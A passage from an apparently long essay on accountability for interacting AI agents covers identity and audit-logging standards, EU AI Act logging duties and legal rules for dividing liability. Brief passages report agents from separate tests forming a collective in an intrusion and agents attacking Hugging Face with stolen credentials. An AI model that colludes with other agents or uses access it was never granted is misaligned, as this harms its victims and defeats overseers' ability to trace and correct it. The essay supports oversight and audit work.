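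That proposal came from Vouched, an identity verification company, which donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March. A task force there is now developing it as KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System). It gives each agent an identifier that others can check without consulting a central registry, and represents each delegation as a signed credential with a stated scope. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance. A company can reach the lowest with its existing login system, but only the highest includes unalterable audit records. A supplier told that a customer's agents "support KYA-OS" should therefore ask which level they meet.

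The standards with the clearest legal role are those meant to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, and record keeping is one of the subjects. Their joint committee has worked on a document about logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, which CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt. Both documents were still drafts in 2025.

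### What the standards cover

| Stage | Work | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published | OAuth Token Exchange (IETF) | Who is using whose authority |
| Published | Trace Context and PROV (W3C) | Which steps belong together and what each one used |
| Published | RATS and SCITT architectures (IETF) | Which software wrote a record, and whether anyone changed it later |
| In development by a group | WIMSE architecture and AIMS (IETF) | Which running software made a request |
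| In development by a group | KYA-OS (Decentralized Identity Foundation) | Who authorised an agent from another organisation |
| In development by a group | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | What an agent did, mainly for debugging |
| In development by a group | ISO/IEC 24970 and the European logging document | What an AI system should log |
| Individual proposal | AUDIT architecture and Sato's audit record | Who asked for an action, under what authority, and what followed |
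| Individual proposal | Rosenberg and White's AAuth, and *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* | How authority passes between agents or companies |

Most of these efforts support operator attribution, at least for operators that cooperate. Their records would also help with component attribution, but none defines how to decide which agent caused a failure. This omission is probably sensible, since researchers still disagree about what counts as the decisive error.

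None of them treats a collective as a unit either. The nearest equivalent is an identifier for a shared task. At the Vienna session, Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has a context identifier for agents working towards the same objective, and Hardt described the "mission" in AAuth, which connects many interactions towards one goal. The trace identifier in the AUDIT architecture serves a similar purpose. An investigator could use any of these to collect the records of every agent that worked on Ruth's trip.

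An identifier of this kind exists only if someone starts a task and passes the identifier on. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion started on separate tests and became a collective only later, so each would have carried the identifier of its own test. The agents that overloaded the railway's timetable server came from four unrelated companies and had no common goal, so they would not have shared an identifier either. A standard for such cases would need to let investigators describe a group they discover afterwards, including the evidence that each agent belonged to it and how certain that is.

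### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

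These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control access to education. An assistant that books flights or orders paper would not normally qualify. The Act also leaves the contents of the log fairly open, listing specific minimum entries only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A company could log every output of its agent and still omit the authority behind each action, or the message in which another company's agent passed on the task.

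Srinivasan identifies a related problem. The Act assigns duties to the providers and deployers of a system, but when an agent calls another company's tool during a task, responsibility spreads across the deployer and the companies that supplied the model, the system and the tool. None of them sees the whole chain, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Each party could keep its own logs for six months without anyone being able to link them.

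The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Both timetables start after the July 2026 intrusion. The duties might not have covered it anyway, because the Act generally exempts research and testing that companies carry out before releasing a system.

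### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agents. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users behave responsibly.

The framework suits everyday agents better than the AI Act does, because it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. But it is voluntary, so a company would not be fined for ignoring it. If most careful operators followed it, a claimant could still cite it in court as evidence of what a reasonable operator would have done.

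### Using a trace in a liability claim

Suppose that Ruth set a limit of €300, her ticket cost €900, and she sues for the €600 difference. The exact rules depend on the country and on her contracts, but she would usually have to establish several things, and each calls for different evidence:

1. **Who the defendants are.** The credentials and delegation records connect the three agents to the assistant's maker, the agency and the airline.
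2. **What each of them owed her.** Her contracts and the record of her limit help to show this. A log of actions alone doesn't.
3. **Who broke that duty.** The messages at each handoff show where the limit disappeared.
4. **Whether the breach caused her loss.** A rerun with the limit restored could show that the agents would then have bought a cheaper ticket.
5. **How to divide the loss.** If two companies were at fault, the records give the court something to base the division on.

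The defendants can dispute the trace at any of these points. The airline might argue that the agency altered its log, and Ruth would answer with a receipt from a transparency log or with the assistant's own copy of the message. The agency might admit that it dropped the limit but argue that the airline should have asked for confirmation of such an expensive purchase. The trace can't settle that argument, which is about what the airline ought to have done.

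Srinivasan argues that existing legal doctrines fit such cases badly. When a finished product contains a faulty part, courts can ask who made the part and who assembled the product. This assumes that somebody chose the parts beforehand, but an agent may choose its partners during the task. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work. To apply this rule to agents, a court would need to find the principal who authorised the particular action, and the chain of authority may cross several companies. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable for one harm, but they need evidence of what each contributed.

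Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. When three companies' agents interact, the rule as Srinivasan quotes it seems to deny all three this defence, though she objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses it. The harder problem is that the law doesn't determine how the companies share the damages.

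### Three changes to the law

In a piece on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan proposes three remedies. Regulators would require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. A common identity standard would connect each agent to its developer. Legislators would decide how developers share liability when their agents join up without a human choosing the combination.

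The handoff record would provide most of what Ruth needs, but it should name the operator as well as the developer. If the agency bought a sound agent and gave it bad instructions, the agency is at fault and the developer may not be. The rule would also need to define a handoff broadly enough to cover agents that influence one another through a shared spreadsheet or a package server.

For dividing liability, Srinivasan offers three options without choosing between them. Suppose the court can see that the agency was two thirds responsible for Ruth's loss and the airline one third:

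| Rule | What Ruth can collect | Who needs good records |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | All €600 from either the agency or the airline | Whichever company pays, to recover the other's share |
| Proportional fault | €400 from the agency and €200 from the airline | Ruth, to prove each company's share |
| Presumption against the developer of the agent in charge | €600 from the assistant's developer, unless it shows that others were at fault | The assistant's developer |

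The choice between proportional fault and a presumption also affects whether companies keep records. Under proportional fault, a company may gain from a missing record, because Ruth then can't prove its share. If the agency went bankrupt, she would also lose €400. Under a presumption, the assistant's developer can avoid paying only by producing evidence, so it would have a strong reason to log every handoff and to refuse to deal with agents whose operators keep no records. The presumption could be unfair to a small developer whose agent did nothing wrong but dealt with a large company that won't cooperate, so a court might reasonably count a refusal to share logs against the company that refused.

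### Companies for AIs to run

Far more ambitiously, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court.

The owner's name would solve the problem of thin identity, because every action by the A-corp would lead to a human. Thick identity would come about indirectly:

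1. The A-corp owns resources that AIs need to achieve their goals, such as money or computing power.
2. An AI that controls those resources loses out if it shares them with AIs that want something else.
3. It therefore shares control only with AIs that have the same goals.
4. Over time, each A-corp comes to behave like one agent with stable goals, and fines or damages influence what it does.

The A-corp proposal is the only one discussed here that would treat a collective as a unit. A court could hold the A-corp liable for eighteen copies of Claude without needing to know whether they were one agent or eighteen. In that respect the proposal follows ordinary company law.

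The mechanism relies on some large assumptions. AIs would need to have fairly stable goals, care about the A-corp's resources, and recognise which other AIs shared their aims. Recognising shared aims might be as hard for AIs as it is for researchers. The AIs would also have to act through the A-corp, and agents that use stolen credentials, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, would not reveal its name. If the owner were liable only for what the A-corp held, a victim could win in court and collect very little unless the law also required enough capital or insurance. A register of operators could provide thin identity without meeting all these conditions or letting AIs run companies.

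### Whether to standardise now

Acting soon matters most for records that nobody can recreate later. If the airline never stored Ruth's limit, a standard published next year won't recover it. Delay also means more work to change systems later. At the agentproto session, Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks that each communicate in their own way, so engineers have to write custom software to connect them. Connecting ten frameworks directly takes up to 45 such links and connecting twenty takes up to 190, but with a shared format each framework needs only one.

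Engineers who would prefer to wait also have good arguments. Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass complicated authorisation data between agents safely, and suggested letting others build a working example before the IETF filled the gaps. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier framework that became an RFC but arguably was never deployed. In the DAWN session, Ted Hardie advised the IETF to find out what companies already publish successfully and make that interoperable. A premature standard can also do harm, because companies may build on it and then resist replacing it. Even the names of fields are unsettled, as the repeated changes to OpenTelemetry's agent conventions show.

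Privacy is another reason for care, because the user tracking that Flanagan fears would be hard to undo once thousands of services relied on a permanent identifier.

These arguments apply to different parts of the problem. Engineers have used trace identifiers, signed tokens and hash trees for years, so the IETF could reasonably standardise a small audit record now. Each record would contain a task identifier, the current actor, a pseudonym for the principal, the limits on the actor's authority and a link to the previous record. The standard could leave out the causes of failures and the division of blame, because research on both is still changing. AIMS has shown that a group can make progress by combining existing standards. The worry about overlap also supports a small AUDIT group, provided it takes its identities from WIMSE and OAuth, as Kühlewind promised.

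Even a good standard wouldn't give companies a reason to record evidence against themselves. Logging every handoff helps an operator's engineers fix mistakes, but it also helps people who sue the operator. Ordinary rules on evidence only partly correct this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to newly marketed products from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defendant disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help Ruth recover the price of a ticket. It also requires companies to disclose only the evidence they have, which could favour a company that never kept a log.

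A logging duty would close that gap if breaking it had a legal consequence. Legislators could require operators to record each handoff and let courts presume that a missing record would have supported the victim. Legislators wouldn't have to wait for the IETF to agree on a format, because the rule could specify what an operator must be able to show and leave the method open. A company that wanted to avoid the presumption would then have its own reason to adopt whichever standard emerged.
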